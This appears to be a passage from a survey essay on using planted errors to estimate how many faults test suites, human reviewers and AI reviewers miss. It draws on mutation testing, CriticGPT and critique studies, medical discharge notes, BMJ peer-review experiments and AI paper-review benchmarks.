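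Some researchers have stopped using real faults for this purpose. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a language model a program's existing tests and then has it write mutants. The evaluation uses 542 short Python exercises instead of Defects4J because each exercise comes with a basic set of tests and a much stronger one, so mutants can be classified automatically. A mutant that passes the basic tests and fails the stronger ones is evidently a genuine fault that the basic tests miss. Such mutants can help a programmer improve the tests, but they can't be used to estimate how many faults the basic tests miss, because the selection keeps only mutants that those tests have missed.

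### Faults that nobody has found

Every comparison with "real faults" uses faults that somebody has found, so the sample leans toward faults that are easier to find, as any set of known natural errors does. Even for Space, the original researchers had 33 faults, and others later detected five more.

Researchers then discard many of the faults they do know about. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had labeled as bug fixes. They could compile both versions of the program for 836 of these, reproduce the fault with a test for 437, and separate the fix from unrelated changes for 357. The need for a test excluded faults that no existing test could expose, which matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know what testing misses. Papadakis and colleagues left out another 126 because the experiments would have taken too long. At Google, Petrović and colleagues dropped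 222 bug fixes because checking them would have required running too many tests.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose the 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones in the earlier example, with catch rates of 90% and 10%, are faults in a program. Earlier testing has found 45 easy faults and five hard ones, and researchers use these 50 as their collection of real faults. A new test suite with the same catch rates will catch about 82% of the collection, but only 50% of all the faults. If it also catches 82% of the mutants, they will appear to represent real faults perfectly.

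If a team then uses such mutants on a similar program, Mills's formula gives an estimate of 11 remaining faults when there are actually 50. The detectability ratio was 1 for the known faults, but it is 0.61 for all faults. Collecting thousands more known faults of the same sort would not correct this error.

The easiest faults are missing from these collections too, because programmers usually correct obvious mistakes within minutes and never record them. Papadakis and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to faults that programmers fix before release, since the collections leave those out. The collections therefore tend to contain faults of intermediate difficulty, hard enough to escape the programmer but easy enough for somebody to find later. If the aim is to estimate what remains in a program after its author has checked it, only the absence of hard faults is a problem, because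 the program still contains hard faults but its author has already removed the easy ones.

Researchers could roughly gauge the bias by comparing faults found early with faults found years later. If new test suites caught far fewer of the late ones, the faults that nobody has found yet would probably be even harder to catch. The comparison would show in which direction the known ratio is wrong, but it would not give the ratio for the unfound faults.

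### From test suites to human readers

The selection problem also applies to documents. Changing a sign or a number in a paper resembles an ordinary mutant, but choosing the wrong statistical method is a close counterpart to uncoupled faults such as choosing the wrong algorithm. Planting only small changes is therefore a poor way to estimate how many errors of the larger kind a reader will miss.

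Catch rates measured with tests do not carry over to human readers, because a test detects a fault through what the program does, while a reader has to find it in the code. Suppose a program looks for the first dot in a name when it should look for the last. A test using a name with two dots exposes the fault, however the faulty line is written. A reader sees an ordinary line, and has to know that names can contain several dots and think about what happens when they do. But a reader may recognize a wrong algorithm from its general approach, while a test suite catches it only if one of the inputs gives a wrong result.

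Mutants don't look like real faults. This doesn't affect a test suite, but a human reviewer may notice a planted error because it looks out of place, or overlook it because it is so small.

Coupling is harder to define for readers because reading, unlike a test, is not a fixed procedure. A test that catches a fault once will normally catch it again, but the Boston radiologists found cancers in the laboratory that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic. A reader's nearest equivalent to a test is a specific check, such as adding up every column in a table. A reader who does this will catch wrong totals whether they are planted or natural, while one who only notices that a total looks odd may catch one kind more often than the other.

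Human reviewers may also become less alert when faults are rare, or look harder when they know that some have been planted, whereas a test suite runs the same checks regardless. Researchers can therefore put each mutant in its own copy of the program and run the same tests on every copy, as Andrews and colleagues did with more than 1,100 mutants of Space. No reader could review a document 1,100 times with one new error each time, so an organizer has to plant many errors in the same copy, which raises prevalence. A ratio near 1 for test suites therefore doesn't assure a ratio near 1 for people, even with the same program and the same faults.

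## What people miss in the output of language models

Researchers wanted to know whether AI could help the people who rate a language model's answers, so they began planting errors in the kinds of summaries and code that these models write. Their experiments also measured how much those people miss without help.

### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw. Contractors then looked for flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. The model wrote one set of summaries, and contractors each wrote for two more sets, one as good as they could make it and one meant to mislead. A misleading summary had to be clearly wrong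 but take readers a long time to see through. It might contradict a detail buried in the passage or leave out something important. Its writer recorded the flaw, and there was usually only one per summary.

Readers without help missed the planted flaw 73% of the time. Other readers, who saw up to eight of the model's critiques alongside the summary, missed it 55% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the true improvement could be from about 4 to 32 points.

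The paper's best-known result, that critiques helped readers find about 50% more flaws, counts every criticism readers made, including invalid ones. The writers of the misleading summaries judged that 73% of the criticisms made without help were valid, compared with 71% of those made with it. With help, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

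Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told readers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, but to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Readers who followed these instructions must have thought they were nearly done when they stopped, yet without help they had missed almost three quarters of the planted flaws. The Bosch engineers guessed their own catch rates fairly well, but they were checking short code modules. People may judge their own thoroughness less well when they check prose.

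These results allow a rough check of Mills's formula. Besides the planted flaw, readers made an average of 0.18 valid new criticisms per misleading summary without help and 0.24 with it. If these were natural flaws and each summary had one planted flaw, the formula divides them by the share of planted flaws caught, which gives 0.18/0.27 = 0.67 natural flaws per summary without help and 0.24/0.45 = 0.53 with it. Both groups read the same summaries, so the estimates should agree, and they do within their standard errors of about 0.22 and 0.15. This does not show that the detectability ratio is 1, because the estimates would also agree if natural flaws were only half as easy to catch as planted ones, as long as the critiques raised both catch rates by the same factor.

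The model's own summaries are less informative because nobody knew how many flaws they had. Unaided readers criticized 54% of them, and readers given critiques criticized 78%. Unaided readers therefore seem to have found nothing wrong with many flawed summaries, although some of the additional criticisms were probably mistaken and most were minor.

### Bugs hidden in ChatGPT's code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried the idea on code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in short Python programs that ChatGPT had written for users. In the paper's example, a function is supposed to make n separate empty lists. The altered version looks reasonable, but it makes one list and refers to it n times. The code works until somebody edits one of the lists, which changes them all.

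The contractor who planted a bug described it as if they had caught it in a code review. They then ran a model critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to check that the critic missed the bug at least once. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has only a 27% chance of passing this check, while a bug it catches half the time has an 88% chance. The rule therefore removes mostly bugs that are easy for the model, which should lower the model's measured catch rate more than a human reviewer's.

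Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. They could run the code and consult manuals. They could also decline tasks, but did so only 4% of the time. A contractor then rated each review from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug. This contractor had read the description of the bug but did not know who or what had written the review.

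The researchers gave the same test to two AI reviewers, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained mainly on altered code. Both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the contractors' catch rate only as an unlabeled bar in a chart. The models' catch rates, read off another chart, were very roughly 70% to 80%, so the contractors must have missed a considerable share.

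McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' misses, in order of importance:

1. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments.
2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

They add that other people could surely have done better than the models. But these contractors came from the pool whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so the flaws they missed are the ones that matter for training.

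Part of the gap in catch rates between the models and the contractors may come from how readily a reviewer reports problems. A review that makes more claims is more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include one that does not exist. The contractors invented far fewer bugs than the models did and made fewer trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments fell between the two. A fairer comparison would measure catch rates at the same number of false alarms.

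The models in this experiment are long out of date, so their catch rates are weak evidence about AI reviewers today. The contractors' results are still more relevant, but the code that people review has changed. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it improves, and that the study covered only short answers.

### Planted bugs and bugs that people had already caught

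The researchers also had a set of natural bugs from ChatGPT answers where a human rater had given a low score and described a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average than these natural bugs and harder for people to catch. McAleese and colleagues describe the planted bugs as "quite different" from a language model's natural errors.

This comparison suggests that the detectability ratio is above 1, but the set contained only natural bugs that somebody had already caught. If the bugs that raters overlooked are much harder to catch, the ratio for all natural bugs could be below 1.

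The researchers' measure of difficulty may also exaggerate the difference. They compared how often a human review was comprehensive, meaning it missed no clear and severe problem. Altered code can contain ChatGPT's own bugs as well as the planted one, so a reviewer may have to find more problems for a comprehensive review. The planted bugs would then look harder to catch even if they were not.

Training can change how well an AI reviewer catches planted errors relative to natural ones. Before the researchers added a search procedure that made its reviews longer, CriticGPT had a bigger advantage over ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. So a developer who trains and tests an AI reviewer on errors from the same source will probably overestimate how well it catches natural ones.

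The researchers also ran a leak test, in which small classifiers had trouble telling altered code from untouched code. Larger ones did better, perhaps because they recognized the bugs themselves. Each planted bug was in one place, but OpenAI says real mistakes are sometimes spread across many parts of an answer, a difference this kind of test cannot reveal.

In another experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and ran test cases to see which ones worked. The errors were natural, and because people didn't have to find them first, the sample does not lean toward errors that people notice. Contractors then saw one working and one failing solution to the same problem and had 20 minutes to choose the working one without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from a model did not help significantly.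 But the contractors knew that exactly one of the two solutions was wrong and could be right half the time by guessing, so the experiment does not give an ordinary miss rate.

### Answers that a rater had called flawless

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers the first rater had marked as flawless.

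The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a check in which no critic had picked out suspicious answers first, so the two figures don't show that the critiques helped people find four times as many bad answers. Suppose there are 1,000 supposedly flawless answers and CriticGPT flags 250 of them. Then 24% of the flagged answers is 60, which is also 6% of 1,000. The critiques would have narrowed the search without increasing the number of bad answers found. If CriticGPT had flagged all 1,000, the 24% would mean 240 bad answers, and the critiques would have helped people find four times as many.

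Contractors who see a critique may also accept a complaint that is wrong, so some of the 24% may be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make mistakes after seeing a problem the model invented.

Neither percentage is a miss rate, because both leave out the bad answers that the first raters caught. With 60 bad answers among the 1,000 that passed, the miss rate would be 6% if the first raters had caught another 940 bad answers, and 50% if they had caught only another 60.

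### Students who repaired planted and natural bugs

Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* that planted bugs were easier to deal with than natural ones. They studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Each student described a task to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a C program, and hidden tests then checked it. If the program failed, the student saw it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the same model wrote up to five faulty versions, and the student saw the first one that ran but failed a test. In a program that adds binary numbers, for example, the model planted a bug by setting the initial carry to 1 instead of 0.

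| | Planted bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| First response succeeded | 90% | 51% |
| First response succeeded, students who edited the code | 92% | 63% |
| First response succeeded, students who wrote a new prompt | 88% | 43% |
| Median size of an edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

These figures measure repair, not detection. The students knew that the program had failed a test before they started looking for the bug. In an ordinary review, nobody tells the reviewer there is a bug, and a one-character error can be easy to fix but very hard to notice.

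The two groups of bugs also arose in different circumstances. A student got a planted bug only after writing a prompt good enough to produce a correct program, which was more likely if the task was easy or the student had understood it. In the hardest task, adding binary numbers, 93% of the students' first responses were to natural bugs and 4% to planted ones. In an easier task, counting the negative numbers in a list, the shares were 33% and 50%. Students succeeded more often after planted bugs in each of the four tasks with enough data, so the mix of tasks does not explain the whole difference. But even within a task, the planted bugs went to students whose prompts had worked, so Pădurean and colleagues do not claim that planted bugs are inherently easier.

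The success rate for new prompts is especially hard to interpret. The researchers counted a prompt as successful if the resulting program would have passed the tests before the system planted another bug in it. A student who had just received a planted bug had already written a successful prompt, and could succeed again by more or less repeating it. The success rates for students who edited the code are more informative, and the gap is smaller there.

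How each team made its bugs helps explain why OpenAI and Auckland got opposite results. OpenAI's contractors tried to be subtle and checked their bugs against a critic, while in Auckland a model made small, local changes to working programs. Many of the natural bugs in Auckland came from an incomplete or mistaken description of the task. Students who rewrote their prompts in response to natural bugs often corrected the function's inputs and outputs or explained the task differently. A small change to a correct program cannot imitate a program written for the wrong task. To plant that kind of error, an organizer could alter the request, have the model answer it, and show reviewers the answer with the original request.

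### Experts in medicine, law and code

Most of the people in these experiments were not specialists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested experts. Specialists marked the errors in long answers to difficult questions, and for several types of material the study measured how well another expert recognized those errors. The table shows the results. Lojban is an invented language with a strict grammar.

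| Material | Origin of the errors | Flawed items missed | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 56% | 8% |
| Sentences about US law | models arguing for right and wrong answers | 18% | 4% |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | models arguing for right and wrong answers | 13% | 1% |
| Sentences about surgery | models arguing for right and wrong answers | 10% | 9% |
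| Python programs | bugs planted by GPT-4 | 2% | 1% |

The figures for surgery come from a majority vote of three clinicians, and the other figures come from one expert per item. Experts missed 56% of the natural errors in medicine and 2% of the planted errors in code. Dividing one catch rate by the other would not give a detectability ratio, because the subjects and reviewers differed. Measuring the ratio would require planted and natural errors in the same material, with the same people reviewing both.

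The medical questions were unusually difficult. The researchers chose them so that GPT-4 had answered 80% incorrectly, and the clinicians who marked the errors spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The clinicians disagreed with each other on 39% of the questions, and most of them practiced in the UK, whereas the exam was American, so some of the apparent misses may be legitimate differences of opinion. But the researchers also excluded 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. This probably removed some faulty exam questions, but also some of GPT-4's most convincing mistakes.

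In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, people without special expertise accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before the model was trained with RLHF. The clinicians had much harder questions, so their higher miss rate does not mean that expertise is useless, but it does show that an expert's approval can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Some language models did better than the clinicians on the same material. One of them, o3-mini from early 2025, recognized 78% of the flawed medical answers and flagged none of the sound ones.

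The 2% miss rate for Python is far lower than the rate OpenAI found when experienced programmers looked for planted bugs in the same language. One likely reason is that Recchia and colleagues asked reviewers to judge a single program and supply either a test it failed or four tests it passed. A reviewer who has to supply tests is less likely to accept code because it looks right. The programs were also written for contest problems with exact specifications, whereas a user's request to ChatGPT may leave room for interpretation. In addition, the 2% is based on how often a second reviewer agreed with the first, not on how often either found every bug.

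Telling reviewers what to expect may have changed their judgments in the medical part. After 149 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 had answered only 20% of the questions correctly. For the one clinician who worked on all 319 questions, agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who divided the questions among themselves, hardly changed. The warning may have helped the first clinician, but practice could also explain the improvement, since the warning was not randomly assigned.

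### Recognizing an error without identifying it

A reviewer can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, so Recchia and colleagues also had a language model check whether the expert's explanation described the same error as the reference. In law, the expert flagged 82% of the flawed sentences but gave a matching explanation for only 59%. The figures were 44% and 34% for the medical exam answers, 90% and 85% for surgery, and 87% for both measures in Lojban.

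Counting a catch only when the reviewer explains the error correctly raises the miss rate in law from 18% to 41%. Some of the mismatches may be due to mistakes by the model that compared the explanations, or to sentences with more than one error. But the stricter rule is usually better for planted errors, because a reviewer who flags the right sentence for an unrelated reason has not found the error. The organizer should choose the rule before the review and use it for natural errors as well.

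### Sentences on which the experts disagreed

The miss rates for law, Lojban and surgery leave out disputed sentences. In surgery, two reviewers read 2,383 sentences. Both flagged 598, only one flagged another 479, and neither flagged the other 1,306. The researchers then tested other experts only on sentences where the first two agreed. The disputed sentences include any errors that only one reviewer caught, so dropping them makes the material easier.

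The overlap formula shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose that all 479 disputed sentences contained errors and that each reviewer found half of them. Each reviewer would then have found about 838 errors, and the estimated total would be 838²/598, or about 1,173. Together the reviewers would have missed about 96 errors, and each alone would have missed 29% of the total. If half of the disputed flags were false alarms, the estimated total would be about 862 and each reviewer's miss rate would be 17%.

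Both figures are well above the 10% in the table, but that 10% is for a vote of three clinicians, which should be more reliable than one reviewer. A single reviewer's true miss rate could be even higher, because the estimated total number of errors is too low. Some errors are harder to catch than others, and for five of the 55 surgery questions, the researchers let one reviewer see the other's conclusions, both of which lower the estimate.

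### Errors in medical notes

Doctors increasingly edit notes drafted by language models, so researchers can study natural errors in ordinary work. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 such drafts, which six physicians used to write discharge notes. The audit found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in.

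That is a miss rate of one in six for a natural error, with a 95% interval from less than 1% to 64%. The error was the only one of its kind in 50 drafts. At that rate, a hospital would need about 5,000 drafts to collect 100 inventions, and someone would have to check all of them carefully enough to find the inventions the physicians missed. Planting errors in copies of old drafts would be much quicker, but it would make errors more common than they are in practice.

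The omissions were harder to classify. When the same six physicians wrote the notes without the model, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. The items may have been too unimportant to mention, in which case a physician who left a draft unchanged had not missed an error. An organizer who plants an error by deleting a passage at random may also remove something unimportant, and could check by asking several experts beforehand whether a good note needs it.

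*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, also points out that important omissions may be particularly easy to miss. It cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes. But those notes came from speech recognition, and a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, while an invented detail such as a splint fits naturally into a note about an injured arm.

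Fluent writing may hide errors from other readers as well as doctors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed over three rounds of chatbot evaluations that people relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written but wrong answers as credible. A model's natural errors usually appear in the same fluent prose as the rest of its answer. An error inserted by hand may interrupt that prose and be easier to notice, so planted errors are probably more realistic if the model writes the altered passage.

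## What human and AI reviewers miss in scientific papers

A journal can test experts on a task close to their ordinary work by sending them a manuscript with planted errors. Baxt and colleagues did this at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in 1998. According to the medical blog KevinMD (2013), the journal made up a manuscript full of major and minor errors and gave it to 203 reviewers.

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, altered a real paper instead. They added weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Some of the reviewers knew who had written it, and some had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures made a difference. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, has described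 planting eight errors in a paper and finding that no reviewer spotted more than five, according to a letter in Times Higher Education. If this was the same experiment, the reviewers caught about a quarter of the errors on average. (Smith's figure of 300 reviewers does not match, so it may not have been.)

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger experiment with 609 *BMJ* reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of randomized trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They sent the papers out several months apart. In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They therefore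 missed between 67% and 71% of the major errors.

In all three papers, reviewers most often found biased randomization, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to treatments. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps because a reviewer needs outside knowledge to notice them.

Reviewers also differed a lot in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally good and had caught each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. A catch rate from two or three referees may therefore reflect those particular referees more than peer review in general.

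### What training changed

After the first paper, one group of *BMJ* reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96, and the package group 3.14. About six months after that, the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37, and the differences were no longer significant after adjustment for the reviewers' results on the first paper.

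In 2023, Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* found only this trial that measured error detection. Reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, figures that apparently come from the third paper. The review rates the evidence as low-certainty. Even the trained reviewers missed almost two thirds of the major errors.

The untrained group found about half an error fewer, on average, in the second paper than in the first, and then recovered, although each paper had nine major errors. The errors in the second paper were probably harder to catch, which is a reason to use several documents when measuring a catch rate.

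The conditions differed somewhat from those of ordinary review. Schroter and colleagues did not pay the reviewers and told them that the papers were part of a study. Some reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles, and either assumed that they must be good or realized that someone had altered them and looked harder. The papers were also much worse than those the *BMJ* normally sends out for review, so the low-prevalence effect could make reviewers miss even more in ordinary work.

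Reviewers may also miss more errors when a paper reports a positive finding. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions contained the same errors and differed only in whether the treatment had made a difference. Reviewers found more of the errors in the version that reported no difference. Planting errors only in papers with positive findings may therefore underestimate the catch rate for the journal as a whole.

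### Reviewers who stop at a fatal flaw

The letter in Times Higher Education came from one of Smith's reviewers. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper could never be published, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. Since the catch rate includes only what a reviewer reports, every planted error not on the list counted as missed. But the reviewer may have noticed others, and the editors had enough information to reject the paper.

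Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. But this cannot explain most of the misses by reviewers who did not recommend rejection. In the study, those reviewers found fewer errors than the ones who did. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had identified the biased randomization, compared with less than 40% of the others. All three papers should have been rejected, but 24% of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second.

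A paper with nine major errors is easier to judge correctly than a paper with one. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each error independently, the chance of catching at least one of the nine is 1 − 0.71⁹, or 95%. If the paper had only one error, the same reviewer would miss it 71% of the time. A journal that wants to know how often bad papers get through should therefore plant a single fatal error in each copy and count how many reviewers recommend acceptance.

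Reviewers who stop early can also distort an estimate of how many errors remain. If they report a random selection of what they noticed, the counts of planted and natural errors fall in the same proportion, and Mills's formula still works on average. If they report only the worst flaws, and the organizer planted mostly major errors, they will report a larger share of the planted errors than of the natural ones, and the estimate will be too low. Two reviewers who each list the three worst flaws will also tend to choose the same ones, which makes an estimate based on their overlap too low. An organizer who wants a catch rate should ask reviewers to list every error, even in a hopeless paper.

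### Readers who missed 95% of the natural errors

People did much worse on the natural errors in a published heart trial. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 readers to check the trial report's tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. One table gave 18.1% of a group of 200 patients, which is not a whole number of people. The report contained 39 known discrepancies. Readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often, and nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a scale of heart failure.

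Before the study, the researchers had found 37 of the discrepancies in a prolonged analysis. The readers found two more, so others may remain.

Dividing this catch rate of about 5% by the *BMJ* reviewers' 29% gives 0.16, but that is not a detectability ratio. Half of the readers were medical students, and those who recorded their time spent a median of 20 minutes. Published researchers who spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%. The discrepancies had survived peer review and a later re-examination by the journal, so many of the easier errors had probably already been caught. The two sets of errors also required different skills, such as arithmetic to find an impossible percentage and knowledge of how trials work to notice biased randomization.

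*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of published randomized trials. This result and the previous one suggest that people catch natural errors less often than planted ones, but neither study tested the same people on both kinds.

### Harder errors for newer models

AI reviewers have much higher catch rates in some tests, but those rates depend heavily on how hard the organizer makes the errors to find. Litvak discarded the first batch of errors planted in psychology papers because the models caught nearly all of them. The final test used 100 harder errors from a list of 62 types. In one paper, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires, and in another, a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The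 best model caught 71% of these harder errors.

One deletion removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and any excluded data, and no system caught it. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the researchers ran many analyses and published only the best, so a careful referee would ask.

The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors, while the commercial system Reviewer3 made 125 and caught 30. But GPT-5.5 with less reasoning made 704 comments and caught only 66 errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right. An editor would have to read about 50 comments per paper to benefit from the best result.

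### Four types of error at three levels of severity

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms. They used 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the tested models' training data. Each reviewer read one unaltered and three altered copies of every paper. Each altered copy had four planted errors, one per type, except for one paper that had too few equations for the mathematical errors. The researchers spread the errors across three copies to keep each copy closer to a real paper.

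A language model planted 357 errors at three levels of severity. These examples show the levels for numerical errors:

- **Subtle:** The abstract gives the upper end of a range as 0.35, while the rest of the paper gives 0.34.
- **Clear:** A method is supposed to be about 200 times faster, but it reduces the running time from 13 hours to 6 minutes instead of 4.
- **Blatant:** About 40% of a set of models are physically impossible, and "the remaining 75%" are acceptable.

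The table shows average catch rates for the systems that caught more than a handful of errors, ten in astrophysics and nine in machine learning.

| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
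| Mathematics | astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics | machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| General | machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The general errors show how hard it is to grade severity in advance. The "subtle" ones were mostly small slips such as typos, which can be easy to see even though they are trivial. The systems caught them more often than "clear" errors such as a reference to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper.

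Citation errors were the hardest to catch because the paper itself often contains no sign of them. An altered sentence might misquote a result from another paper, and a reviewer without that paper can only rely on memory. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, downloads and reads some of the cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning it caught 53%, but three systems that did not read the cited papers caught 58–60%. The models had apparently learned that field's literature better, and anyone familiar with the field could spot more of its errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

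Skepthical had the highest overall catch rate in astrophysics, 71%. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest in machine learning, 81%. Two small models trained specifically to review papers did worst, catching less than 3% of the errors in each field.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by collecting each system's clear complaints about the unaltered copies and having programs and other language models check them. Apart from the two small models, every system had a false-positive rate below 9% in astrophysics, and six of nine were below 10% in machine learning. The other three ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

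This rate is the share of *complaints* that are false, whereas a false-alarm rate in signal detection theory is the share of *sound passages* that a reviewer flags. A reviewer who makes ten times as many complaints at the same false-positive rate raises ten times as many false alarms. Three of Skepthical's 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers (2.8%) were clearly false.

Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. The checkers judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general complaints. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers counted ambiguous complaints separately, and the models judging the general complaints often disagreed.

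Changing the prompt can reduce an AI reviewer's false alarms but also the number of errors it catches. With a short prompt naming the four types of error, GPT-5.5 caught 69% of the planted errors in astrophysics, and 17% of its complaints were false. With a prompt more than ten times as long, it caught 61%, and only 3% of its complaints were false. A benchmark that reported only catch rates would rank the short prompt higher.

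Even "unaltered" papers contain errors, since most of Skepthical's complaints were either genuine or too ambiguous to dismiss. Skepthical therefore reviewed papers that contained both planted and natural errors, but we still can't calculate a detectability ratio because nobody knows how many natural errors it missed.

The researchers also checked whether a blatant error distracts a reviewer from others in the same copy. Each copy had four errors. Systems caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, but these differences could be due to chance. Because no copy had only one error, the comparison does not show whether an error is easier or harder to catch alone.

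### What the overlap between AI reviewers would have shown

Both benchmarks can also be used to check capture–recapture with AI reviewers, because the number of planted errors is known. All of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. If every error had been equally easy to catch and the systems had been independent, the chance of all 11 listed systems missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. An estimate based on those assumptions puts the number of missed errors at practically zero, when it was actually seven.

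Capture–recapture also underestimated the number of missed errors for two quite different systems reviewing astrophysics papers. Skepthical caught 125 of the 177 errors, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught 108 with detailed instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between the errors they caught, which implies that both caught about 87 of the same errors. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is then 125 × 108/87, or about 155. Together the systems found about 146 different errors, so the formula estimates that they missed nine, when they actually missed about 31.

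For numerical errors alone, the correlation was only about 0.04, and the same calculation gives nearly the true total. Estimating each type of error separately may therefore help, at least when the two reviewers work in different ways. Claude Code wrote programs to check calculations, while Skepthical extracted numbers from the text and ran them through fixed checks. Two runs of the same model are much less useful. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeats found no additional errors.

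### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on planted and natural errors, using different papers for each. The planted errors went into 257 papers from AI conferences. A language model mapped how the statements in each paper support one another, and the researchers planted contradictions at different distances from the main claims. A contradiction of a main claim has distance 0, and one of a minor detail might have distance 5. They made 1,164 altered copies, each with one contradiction.

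The researchers' own review system, based on the model Claude Sonnet 4, read each paper in three passes. It caught more than 70% of the gravest errors, which were contradictions at distance 0 from the main claims, if an error counts as caught when any of four reviews mentioned it. The catch rate fell as the distance from the main claims grew. The best of the three older systems caught roughly 18% of the gravest errors.

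For natural errors, the researchers used papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained the mistake in a comment. Son and colleagues, and separately Zhang and Abernethy, built collections of such papers in 2025, but they tested models with prompts written specifically to find errors. Teo and colleagues instead had review systems write reviews of the papers in Zhang and Abernethy's collection. Their system identified 26% of the errors when raising a similar concern counted, and 16% when the review had to match the author's comment exactly.

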